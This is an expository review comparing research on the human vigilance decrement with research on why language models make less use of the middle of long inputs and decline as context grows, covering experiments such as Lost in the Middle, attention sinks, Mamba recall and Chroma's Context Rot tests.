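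The third experiment tested why feedback works. One group of students received it throughout, another for the first five of ten blocks, and a third not at all. If feedback mainly motivates people, its benefit should disappear when it stops, but some should last if feedback teaches them to notice when they are slipping. But feedback made no difference. All 281 students were at the University of Notre Dame, while those in the earlier experiments were at two less selective universities. Robison and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the Notre Dame students had scored much higher on three reasoning tests. In an analysis that included these scores, feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all.

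Robison and colleagues suspect that high scorers already monitor their own performance well enough. Their guess is reasonable, but they had not planned the analysis, and the two groups of students differed in other ways, including where they did the task.

Earlier research suggests that feedback need not be accurate to help. In several experiments, feedback unrelated to people's actual performance also helped them, and in another, asking people to judge their own performance reduced the decrement about as much as real feedback. Perhaps inaccurate feedback and self-judgment help by prompting people to check how they are doing. There is also some evidence that the benefit of feedback lasts. In a later test without feedback, soldiers who had trained with feedback to spot improvised explosive devices detected more of them than soldiers who had trained without it, but their detection still declined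 during the test.

### Money

According to the opportunity-cost model, paying people should prevent the decline. In an earlier study by Michael Esterman's group in Boston, rewards for good performance raised accuracy throughout a task, but performance still declined as much as it did without rewards, which looks like depletion.

But the researchers noticed a flaw in this argument. If people earn a little for each correct response, the amount they can still earn shrinks as the task goes on, so they have less reason to keep concentrating. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, compared this arrangement with one that kept the stakes constant.

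People watched photographs that changed gradually from one to the next every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a key for city scenes, which made up 90 percent of the pictures, and held back for mountains. Each person started with $18. In the small-loss version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the large-loss version, they would lose all $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked by a green outline, but nothing if they pressed for any other. They expected the marked mountain at a random moment, but it always came after ten minutes, and the analysis used only those ten minutes.

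Each of the four groups had 18 people, though one person's results were excluded. Everyone did the task twice. The table shows the average change in d′ per minute.

| First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
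| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

People's detection did not reliably decline in the large-loss version when they did it second, whichever version they had done first. They got no more rest in this version than in the others, so depletion alone cannot easily explain the result.

Among people who did the large-loss version first, one group declined as much as people with no money at stake, while another showed no reliable decline. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may need extra mental resources, or that people have to know how long and difficult a task is before they can pace themselves. With only 18 people in a group, the difference might also be due to chance. The task lasted only ten minutes, so a decline could have appeared later.

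Other studies have offered people money after their performance had already fallen. Esterman and colleagues describe one in which people worked for two hours before learning that they could earn rewards for good performance. Their performance recovered, and so did the widening of their pupils in response to events, a sign of alertness. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Luna, Tortajada and colleagues, 2022) cites another study, in which an unexpected reward after an hour restored performance only partly. People evidently still had some capacity in reserve after a long session, though perhaps less than they started with.

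### Executive control

Luna and colleagues examined resource-control theory's distinctive prediction, that executive control and detection decline together. They reanalysed data from 617 people who had done the test with the occasionally misplaced arrow, keeping 589 of them. The test lasted about 33 minutes without a break. On most trials, people saw a row of five arrows and reported which way the middle one pointed. Arrows on either side that point the other way slow people down and cause mistakes. The size of this effect is one measure of executive control, because it shows how well people can ignore distractions. On a fifth of the trials, the middle arrow was clearly too high or too low, and people had to press a different key.

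Over the six blocks, conflicting arrows disrupted people more, a sign of declining executive control, and people noticed fewer of the misplaced arrows. Detection also fell more steeply among the third of people whose executive control declined most than among the third whose control declined least or improved.

But the two declines were only weakly correlated (−0.14), so one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people in the other. The true correlation could be stronger, because the measure of how each person's control changed was unreliable. However, people whose control did not decline still detected fewer misplaced arrows as time went on, contrary to the theory.

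The test also included a counter that people had to stop as quickly as possible. On this part, people whose control held up slowed down more, the reverse of what the theory predicts, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Luna and colleagues found the same link between control and detection in data from another 340 people, and concluded that something else must also contribute to the decrement. Their data cannot show which decline causes the other. In another group's experiment, people who first did an activity meant to tire their executive control declined no faster in a vigilance task than people who had not.

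### Rare signals

Probability matching explains a fall in detection without assuming that anything about the observer has got worse. With the hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 used in earlier examples, an observer who sees 1,000 events, ten of them signals, would make about 59 reports. To match the number of reports to the number of signals without any change in sensitivity, the observer would have to become much stricter about what to report, and the hit rate would fall to 0.61. If 100 of the events were signals, the same observer could match reports to signals with a hit rate of 0.81.

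The psychologist A. Craig used this idea to analyse 30 published studies. He tracked how the ratio of reports to signals changed during each watch. People tended to report too often at first, and the ratio then fell towards one. Craig concluded that this adjustment was a major reason observers become stricter.

A falling ratio isn't conclusive, though, because an observer who lapses more often also makes fewer reports. The explanation also implies that detection should hardly decline in people who already know how rare the signals are, yet it declined in wartime radar operators despite their extensive training. They might still have expected too many signals if their training had included more of them than real patrols did.

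Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment with rows of disks gives more direct evidence because it varied how common signals were, from 2 to 36 percent of events. People had more hits and more false alarms when signals were more common, and the number of signals they reported fell more over time when signals were rarer.

Something similar happens when people search pictures for an object, as airport baggage screeners and radiologists do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. The searchers could look at each picture for as long as they wanted, but they tended to give up too soon when targets were rare.

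In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the errors to a stricter criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade people to use a better criterion failed. People did adopt one when the search was occasionally interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and they were told whether they were right. They kept it when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

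The low-prevalence effect is a difference between searches for common and rare targets, while the vigilance decrement is a change during a single watch. But the effect shows that rarity by itself can make people miss targets they would otherwise have found, which makes Craig's explanation more plausible. It also suggests that feedback can help by correcting people's idea of how often targets appear, as well as by encouraging them.

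### Rats, spiders and caffeine

Other animals also show a vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which two-year-old rats got worse at a vigilance task over time, and nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed the decline. They also reproduce a comparison between people and jumping spiders, whose responses declined in a very similar way. A later experiment found that the spiders' responses declined less after they were given caffeine.

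These findings suggest that part of the decrement is bodily, since mind-wandering is unlikely to explain why a spider gets worse. But the spiders' decline could also be habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. Jane Mackworth proposed in the late 1960s that habituation and falling arousal cause the decrement in people as well. Habituation occurs throughout the animal kingdom, so spiders and people might share it without having much else in common mentally.

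Caffeine has also helped people in some experiments, according to Hemmerich and colleagues. In one, it helped them keep responding quickly to a counter, while moderate exercise reduced their decline in noticing misplaced targets. Caffeine makes people more alert without giving the brain much fuel, so its effects point more to a drop in arousal than to a lack of energy. But a stimulant could also make a dull task feel more worth doing.

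Dolphins appear to be an exception. In one study, dolphins kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours without a break. The researchers thought this was probably because dolphins can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

### Why no single theory is enough

Klein and Feltmate argue that no single theory will explain the decrement, a view Donald Broadbent had reached by 1971. They blame part of the slow progress on how researchers test theories. Supporters of a theory typically derive a prediction from it, change one feature of a task, and treat a positive result as support for the theory and evidence against its rivals. But because many things affect the decrement, researchers can usually find a result that favours their own explanation. Sleep loss and alcohol make the decrement worse, while interruptions, feedback and stimulants can reduce or even prevent it.

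Some experiments now test several explanations at once. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people across two experiments watch for targets while doing a tracking task in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. The pace of the targets and other items varied between fast and slow. If overload causes the decrement, performance should fall mainly when items come quickly, and if boredom causes it, mainly when they come slowly. If people are shifting their effort to whatever seems more worthwhile, one task should get worse while the other stays steady or improves. Different measures began to decline at different times, depending partly on the pace, and Rann and Almor concluded that they needed elements of all three explanations to explain the results.

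Klein and Feltmate think that each theory contains some truth, and that several of the processes often operate together, to degrees that vary with the situation. Someone who starts a watch expecting too many signals may, in the first few minutes, become stricter about what counts as one, and then lapse more often as boredom sets in. Feedback might correct the expectation, and a telephone call might interrupt the boredom, but neither would help an observer much if they had not slept.

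## Why models make less use of the middle of a long input

How well people detect signals depends on how long they have been watching. A language model has its whole input before it starts to answer, but how well it uses a passage can still depend on where the passage appears. Most explanations of this effect are based on either the model's left-to-right processing or the text it was trained on.

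### Twenty passages and one answer

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that had answers in Wikipedia. For each one, they gave a model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages followed by the question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search program found that did not contain it. Liu and colleagues then moved the passage with the answer to different positions and counted how often the model answered correctly.

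The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in total. The last two columns show how the same models did with no passages, when they had to rely on what they had learned in training, and with only the passage that held the answer.

| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
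| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, which left it slightly less accurate than with no passages. This is the famous result, but the other models varied. LongChat fell 16 points and hardly recovered when the answer was at the end. Claude and MPT stayed within about five points wherever the answer was. Adding 19 other passages lowered their accuracy far more than moving the answer did. Claude's fell from 76 percent to 60 even with the answer in its best position.

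Liu and colleagues tested whether models neglect later search results because they expect them to come in order of relevance. Shuffling the other passages and telling the models that the order was random flattened the curve only slightly. The curve also remained when the researchers replaced the other passages with random ones, which made the right passage easier to spot. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

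The researchers also tried a task with almost no language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude was nearly perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent when the pair was at the worst position in the longest list. When the researchers put the identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages, perhaps because finding an exact match is easy once the target is known, while judging which of 20 relevant passages answers a question remains hard.

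### How far the effect holds in newer models

The U-shape is not universal. In *Lost in the Middle* itself, the smallest of three Llama-2 models used only material near the end of the input well, while the two larger ones did best with material at either end. One experiment in *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed the needed fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than when it was at the start.

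*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites other research that found similar variation. Some models favour the beginning of the input and others the end, and the preference shifts as the input grows. One of these studies found that the effect was marginal in practical search systems, where misleading passages can also occupy the favoured positions.

The most detailed evidence on 2026 models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who moved a school maths problem between the middle and the end of long filler text. They did not test the start, so their results cannot show a U-shape. They also moved the whole problem, including the question, whereas Liu and colleagues moved only the passage that held the answer. All nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested came from Chinese companies, so the study offers no direct evidence about current models from OpenAI, Anthropic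 or Google.

Zhang and colleagues compared five earlier models with four later releases from the same companies. When the filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, three of the four later models stayed within six points of their accuracy at the end of the input at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell from 100 percent to 68, though its predecessor, MiMo-v2-Flash, had fallen much further.

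All four did worse when the filler was maths problems without solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems that each solved.

| Model | End, 8,000 tokens | Middle, 8,000 | End, 64,000 | Middle, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 82 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 84 | 30 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems and could be off by as much as 14 points, so the differences between models are uncertain. But every model lost accuracy in the middle at every length, including 32,000 tokens.

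Zhang and colleagues accept, though, that these losses might be interference from similar questions and have little to do with position as such. Some of their other results fit this. When the filler was Wikipedia and news text, all five earlier models stayed within four points at 8,000 tokens, and three of them did so at 64,000. Only Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, clearly got worse, losing about 30 points at 64,000 tokens. (Zhang and colleagues do not report this condition for the four newer models.)

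Qwen's errors also show one form the interference can take. In the shortest inputs with solved problems as filler, Qwen almost always failed when the target problem was in the middle. Every wrong answer matched the answer to the last filler problem, apparently because the model had continued from the end of the text.

Zhang and colleagues also put the problem in the input twice, at a length of 8,000 tokens and with the filler that had lowered each model's accuracy most. Putting both copies in the middle greatly improved some models' accuracy. Moonshot's Kimi k2.5 rose from 40 percent to 92 percent and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22 to 70, but Qwen stayed at 4. When one copy was in the middle and the other at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end.

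That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that ignored the middle copy and used only the one at the end would score just as well. It shows that the models could solve the problems and that the earlier copy did no harm, but not that they used anything from the middle. At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler, the copy at the end brought two of the four models tested back to their earlier accuracy. The other two remained 10 and 12 points short, which could be chance with only 50 problems. Zhang and colleagues treat the second copy as a diagnostic check and warn against using it as a practical fix.

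### Masking and the pull of the beginning

Liu and colleagues point out that attention can in principle retrieve any token in the context equally well. Researchers have therefore looked for features of the models that make some positions affect the output more than others.

One reason is the causal mask, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first token is therefore available to every later one, while the last is available only to itself. This difference grows across the model's layers, because each layer works on the results of the one before.

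If each token in a three-token input divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer the third token is an equal mixture of all three. The second layer mixes the three updated tokens equally, but the first is still all token 1 and the second is now half token 1. The third token therefore ends up as about 61 percent token 1, 28 percent token 2 and 11 percent token 3. Token 1 has the largest share because it reaches the third token by more routes, even though neither layer gives it extra weight.

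Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this continues in a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Without position encoding, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text means. This result predicts that models use only the beginning well, but they often use the end well too.

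Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, explains why models also use the end of the input more than the middle. The explanation adds residual connections, which real models have but Wu and colleagues' simplified model left out. With these connections, each layer adds its result to the information a token already carries instead of replacing it. The last token therefore keeps some of its own information through every layer.

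Chowdhury considers a model with random weights, before any training. Attention is then roughly equal over all available tokens, as in the example above. For a long input, the influence of a token on the final result, leaving out residual connections, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where x is the token's position as a fraction of the input, H is the number of layers, and an influence of 1 is the average. With one layer, every position has the same influence. With four layers, a token 1 percent of the way through has about 16 times the average influence, and a token halfway through has about a twentieth of it. Residual connections then add a separate peak at the very last token and raise the middle somewhat.

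He tested this on an untrained 24-layer model with 2,048 tokens of input by calculating how much a small change to each token would alter the final state. The effects formed a U-shape across the input that matched the theory almost perfectly. A trained version of the same model kept the broad U-shape but had sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

Chowdhury notes that influence in this sense is not the same as accuracy. His account also leaves a gap at the end of the input, because the peak he derives is at the last token, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment the last tokens belonged to the question, which followed every passage. To help the twentieth passage, the peak would have to spread backwards, which he says happens during training. A tendency present in every untrained model also cannot explain why some trained models favour the start and others the end.

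### Attention sinks

Trained models also give very large attention weights to the first token, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in models of many sizes, including small ones, and with many kinds of input.

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. If A(i,k) is the weight that token i gives to token k in one head, and the input has T tokens, then the average weight that token k receives is

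α(k) = [A(k,k) + A(k+1,k) + … + A(T,k)] / (T − k + 1)

The sum starts at token k because earlier tokens cannot attend to it. Researchers say a head has a sink when this average exceeds a threshold. If each of 1,000 tokens divided its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token would receive an average weight of about 0.0075. A head that exceeds a threshold of 0.8 for the first token gives it more than a hundred times that weight.

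Sinks probably exist partly because attention weights have to sum to one. When nothing in the input is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and a token that adds little information is a harmless place for it. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appeared once a model had been trained effectively on enough text. When they used a form of attention whose weights did not have to sum to one, models with up to a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) developed no sinks.

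Chowdhury instead attributes attention sinks to the causal mask, but the mask seems to explain a different effect. It gives the first token a large total influence across many layers, even when no layer favours that token. A sink is a large attention weight within a single head, and it appears only with training. Neither effect implies that a model uses the first passage well, since the sink may be a token that adds almost nothing to the calculation.

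### Position encoding and the pull of the end

Attention scores do not reflect how far apart two tokens are unless developers build position into the calculation. One method subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens. If the amount is 0.01 per token, then relative to the current token, a token 100 places back has about 37 percent of the weight it would have had without the subtraction, and a token 1,000 places back has less than 0.01 percent. The more common rotary method rotates the lists of numbers that produce the scores by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the score for two tokens depends on the distance between them.

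Wu and colleagues found that both methods make individual layers favour nearby tokens, while the causal mask favours early tokens more strongly as layers accumulate, so tokens in the middle benefit from neither effect. The balance between the two effects depends on the number of layers and the strength of the decay, which could help explain why models differ. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, MPT used the first method and did best when the answer was in the last passage, while LongChat used a rotary method and did best when it was in the first. This comparison doesn't test the theory, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

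Position encoding does not seem to be essential to the U-shape, though. Chowdhury removed the rotary encoding from his untrained model and got nearly the same curve. He argues that developers who try to fix the effect by adjusting position encoding have misunderstood its cause. But his test used an untrained model, and rotation can have no systematic effect on random numbers. The encoding might matter much more once a model has learned to use it.

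Some evidence also links attention weights to performance. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that attention weights over a list of 50 pairs closely followed the pattern of accuracy, and attributes the uneven accuracy largely to the uneven weights.

### What training rewards

A model learns mostly by predicting the next token in ordinary text, and the last few sentences usually matter most for that prediction. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a longer context improved the prediction of only a few tokens. Training therefore rarely rewards a model for finding one sentence in the middle of 30 pages.

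An encoder-decoder model reads its input with an encoder, where each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it, and then writes its answer from left to right. Liu and colleagues tested one such model, Flan-UL2. On inputs no longer than those used in training, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions of the relevant information. On longer inputs, accuracy fell when that information was in the middle. The lack of a mask on the input may have helped, but it did not prevent this drop.

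Instruction tuning is a less likely cause. It might teach models to favour the beginning of an input, because prompts often start with an instruction, but MPT-30B showed a U-shape both before and after instruction tuning. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before tuning and about 4 after.

If ordinary training leads models to make less use of the middle, different training should help. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tests this idea on Mistral-7B. The model was trained on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where the answer depended on one segment of about 128 tokens or on several that the model had to combine. The segments could be anywhere in the text, so the model could not do well by relying on the beginning and end. After this training, it missed much less of the information in the middle. A model's design may still make the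 middle harder to use, but training can remove a good part of the effect.

### Models trained only to remember lists

Salvatore and colleagues trained three models from scratch on memory tasks: two sizes of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI design) and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They trained each model on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns, going through the full set 25 times.

In the free recall task, the model had to output every word on the list in any order, so all positions mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to output only the last one to seven words, with the number chosen at random. The last word was therefore part of every answer, the seventh from the end was part of one answer in seven, and earlier words were never needed. In a third version of the training, the model had to output the last few words and then the whole list.

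The models trained on free recall remembered almost every word. They showed primacy in the order of recall, as they strongly tended to start at the beginning of the list and continue in sequence. The models trained on running span recalled words better the nearer the words were to the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks, their accuracy became U-shaped, meaning they recalled words at the beginning and end better than those in the middle. The Llama model trained on both tasks still recalled nearly every word, but it started from either the beginning or the end.

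The recency result is not very surprising, because the task rewarded recency directly. The primacy result is more interesting, because free recall did not favor any position. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that left-to-right processing caused it, and trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time and keeps a running summary, also tended to start recall at the beginning and recalled the early words almost perfectly. T5, an encoder-decoder model, showed no primacy and was about equally likely to start recall anywhere in the list.

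They then disrupted the attention layers with strong sinks, where the first token received an average weight above 0.8. In free recall, the models lost their primacy effect, and accuracy fell across the whole list, most of all at the first word. Running span performance did not change significantly. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape and became worse throughout the list, while the Llama model became worse only near the beginning.

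Disrupting whole layers could damage much more than the sinks. Salvatore and colleagues partly addressed this by disrupting attention to single positions. At most positions this affected recall of only the nearby words, but at the first token it affected recall of the whole list. So the sink seems to help recall in general, rather than only absorbing unneeded attention weight. It may work differently in a chatbot than in these small, specialised models.

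A second task was closer to ordinary language modelling. The models received a sequence of 64 symbols, then a fragment of it followed by blanks to fill in. Training on fragments from anywhere in the sequence, plus extra fragments from near the end, again produced a U-shape, which was much shallower in the Llama model.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the effect does not mean the information is lost. Their free recall models support this, since they could retrieve the middle of the list when training required it. But the lists were only 64 words long, so the experiments cannot show that models would do as well with 64,000 tokens, where other difficulties may arise.

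### The same curve without attention

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found a U-shape in Mamba models, which have no attention. These models keep a running state of fixed size. At each token, they multiply the old state by a set of numbers that determines how much of it survives, then add some of the new input. They cannot access earlier tokens again, so they cannot recover information the state has lost.

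The researchers gave two Mamba models lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by the first two words of one of them, and asked for the last word. The models did best with statements at the beginning and end of the list. The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied.

Recent inputs dominate because information in the state fades with each step. If 95 percent survives each step, about 8 percent is left after 50 steps. But some channels lose almost nothing, and if 99.9 percent survives each step, about 95 percent is left after 50. Airlangga and colleagues found a small number of such channels, concentrated in certain layers. When they stopped information about the first statement from entering these channels, recall of that statement dropped sharply. Disabling the same number of random channels made little difference.

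Mamba's starting state may explain why it recalls early statements better than middle ones, since slow fading alone would preserve both. Mamba normally starts with a state of zeros. When the researchers started one layer with random values instead, recall in the middle improved and varied less with position overall.

Mamba also shows a U-shaped curve but has no attention weights to concentrate, so attention sinks cannot be necessary for that shape. Like ordinary language models, Mamba processes text from left to right and was trained on similar text.

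### The human counterpart is memory for lists

People produce a similar curve when they recall lists. In Bennet Murdock's 1962 experiments, participants heard a series of unrelated words and then recalled as many as they could in any order. They recalled the last several words best, the first few next best, and all the words in between about equally poorly. Psychologists call this the serial position effect.

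In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that the two ends of the curve have different causes. When people counted aloud for 30 seconds between the end of the list and recall, the last words lost their advantage but the first words kept theirs. Glanzer and Cunitz concluded that memory has two stores. The last words are still in a short-term store when recall begins, unless counting has displaced them. The first words are more likely to have reached a long-term store, usually because people have had more time to rehearse them.

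Airlangga and colleagues ran a similar test on Mamba, putting random tokens between the statements and the question. Recall fell most for the most recent statements, as in people, but it also fell at every other position, so the effect was less confined to the end of the list than it was in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment.

The comparison with human list recall is looser for models with attention. People recalling a list cannot look at it again, whereas a model with attention can still access every token when it answers. If it fails to use a passage from the middle, the failure is in finding the passage or giving it enough weight, not in retaining it. Mamba is closer to human memory in this respect because it has to compress everything into a fixed-size state.

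Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the human and model curves look alike because of the demands on memory. They cite research showing that human forgetting roughly follows the rate at which information stops being useful in the world, and other research showing that when all the items on a list matter equally, the best strategy is to start recalling from the beginning. Models trained under similar demands may arrive at similar solutions, even if the underlying mechanisms differ.

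Whatever causes the position effect, it resembles list memory much more than watch-keeping. In a recall test, as in a long prompt, the whole series arrives before the request for some part of it. People on watch have to respond to each event as it happens, and may never need to recall an earlier one. GPT-3.5-Turbo used the last of 20 passages better than the tenth, and people recall the last words of a list best, but observers usually detect the fewest signals late in the watch.

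Interruptions also have opposite effects on recall and vigilance. Counting for half a minute removed people's advantage in recalling the last words they had heard, while a telephone call during a watch helped Norman Mackworth's observers detect the signals that came next.

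## Why models get worse as a text or conversation grows

Extra text can make a model less accurate even if the passage it needs is in the best position. In the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* experiments, adding 19 other passages made Claude-1.3 much less accurate, even when the passage containing the answer came first or last. The extra passages may have done harm by taking attention weight, by resembling the right one, or simply by making the input longer. Researchers have tried to separate these effects, and they still disagree about whether length alone does harm.

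### How added text dilutes attention

How much attention weight an added token takes from the others depends on its score. Suppose that one relevant token has a score of 8 and that N irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's weight is

w = e⁸ / (e⁸ + N)

The table gives this weight for three lengths, along with the score that the relevant token would need to keep a weight of 0.75.

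| Irrelevant tokens | Weight at a score of 8 | Score needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |

The relevant token's weight collapses as the text grows, but preventing this requires its score to rise by only 2.3 each time the text grows tenfold. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the token's lead over the other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the length to guarantee it a fixed weight.

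Irrelevant text takes far more weight when it resembles the relevant text. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 5 because they are about the same subject. The relevant token's weight drops from 0.23 to 0.02. If the other 9,000 also score 5, it drops to 0.002.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, derived this curve and tested whether accuracy followed it. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that answered a question and many that were either harmless filler or hard distractors, which are passages on the right topic that lack the answer. The first 10 percent of hard distractors usually caused much more than a tenth of the fall in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, they caused 58 percent of it. Accuracy recovered substantially only when filtering left almost no hard distractors. Otherwise, filtering helped mainly by shortening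 the context. That does not show that length itself does harm, because a shorter context with the same proportion of hard distractors also contains fewer of them.

Real models don't have to follow this arithmetic. They have many attention heads, and a single head that gives the relevant tokens a big lead can pass the information on even if most heads miss it. Training on long texts can also teach a model to produce larger leads, because the model computes the scores using numbers it learned.

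Measurements suggest that models do learn this. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes a null model in which the evidence receives attention weight in proportion to its share of the tokens. Under that null model, a sentence of about a dozen tokens would get at most 2 or 3 percent of the weight in a context of 512 tokens or more. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured the weight on such a sentence in five small models, in the attention heads that responded to it most. It averaged between 17 and 31 percent, depending on the model, even in contexts full of similar sentences.

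Developers can also change the attention formula, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes two ways to do so. One adds a learned constant to the denominator, so that a head with no high-scoring tokens passes on very little instead of an average of everything. The other selects the most promising documents first and computes attention over only those.

### Chroma's tests

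The best-known tests of the length effect are in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma sells software that finds the relevant parts of a document collection so that a model does not have to read all of it. The company therefore benefits if people believe long inputs are unreliable, but it published its code so that others could check the results.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiment, they hid one sentence in a long run of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. They tested eight text lengths and put the sentence at 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew but did not vary notably with the sentence's position.

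The decline was steeper when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Models handled these less obvious pairs well in short texts, so the questions themselves were not too hard. Adding a distractor, such as advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, also lowered accuracy. Four distractors lowered it further, and the harm grew with length. Claude models tended to respond to distractors by saying they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

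All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, which is hard to explain. A stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble, and dilution doesn't obviously explain the difference, since both versions contain the same tokens. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may affect how attention works, but does not identify the cause.

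In another test, models had to copy texts of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, except for a single odd word somewhere. Every model got worse as the text grew. Some stopped too early, some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and some wrote words that were not in the text. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. However, copying a longer text also means writing more, which gives a model more chances to lose count.

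Chroma's main experiment probably also fails to isolate the effect of length. The hidden sentences matched a common theme of the surrounding text, so a longer text probably contained more competing material as well as more tokens. A third test, with 306 questions about past chats, compared full histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the extracts. This is good evidence for giving models less text, but the full histories were longer, contained distractors and required the model to find the relevant parts, so the test cannot show which of these made the results worse.

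### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove all distraction. They split short problems into evidence and question and put filler between them. The problems were sums of three variables from a list of 50, school maths, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks.

In separate runs with essays as filler, the researchers also asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24 points. The model could therefore find the evidence when told to recite it, but it may not have used that evidence properly when solving the problems.

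The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Dilution cannot explain a loss in the masked version, because the model draws on the same tokens as in the short version. Only the position numbers differ, with the question now thousands of places after the evidence. Accuracy still fell, as the percentages in the table show.

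| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues concluded that length alone makes models worse, though the effect was much smaller in the commercial models they tested. With 30,000 spaces added as filler, GPT-4o still got every sum right, but lost one point on multiple choice and seven on school maths.

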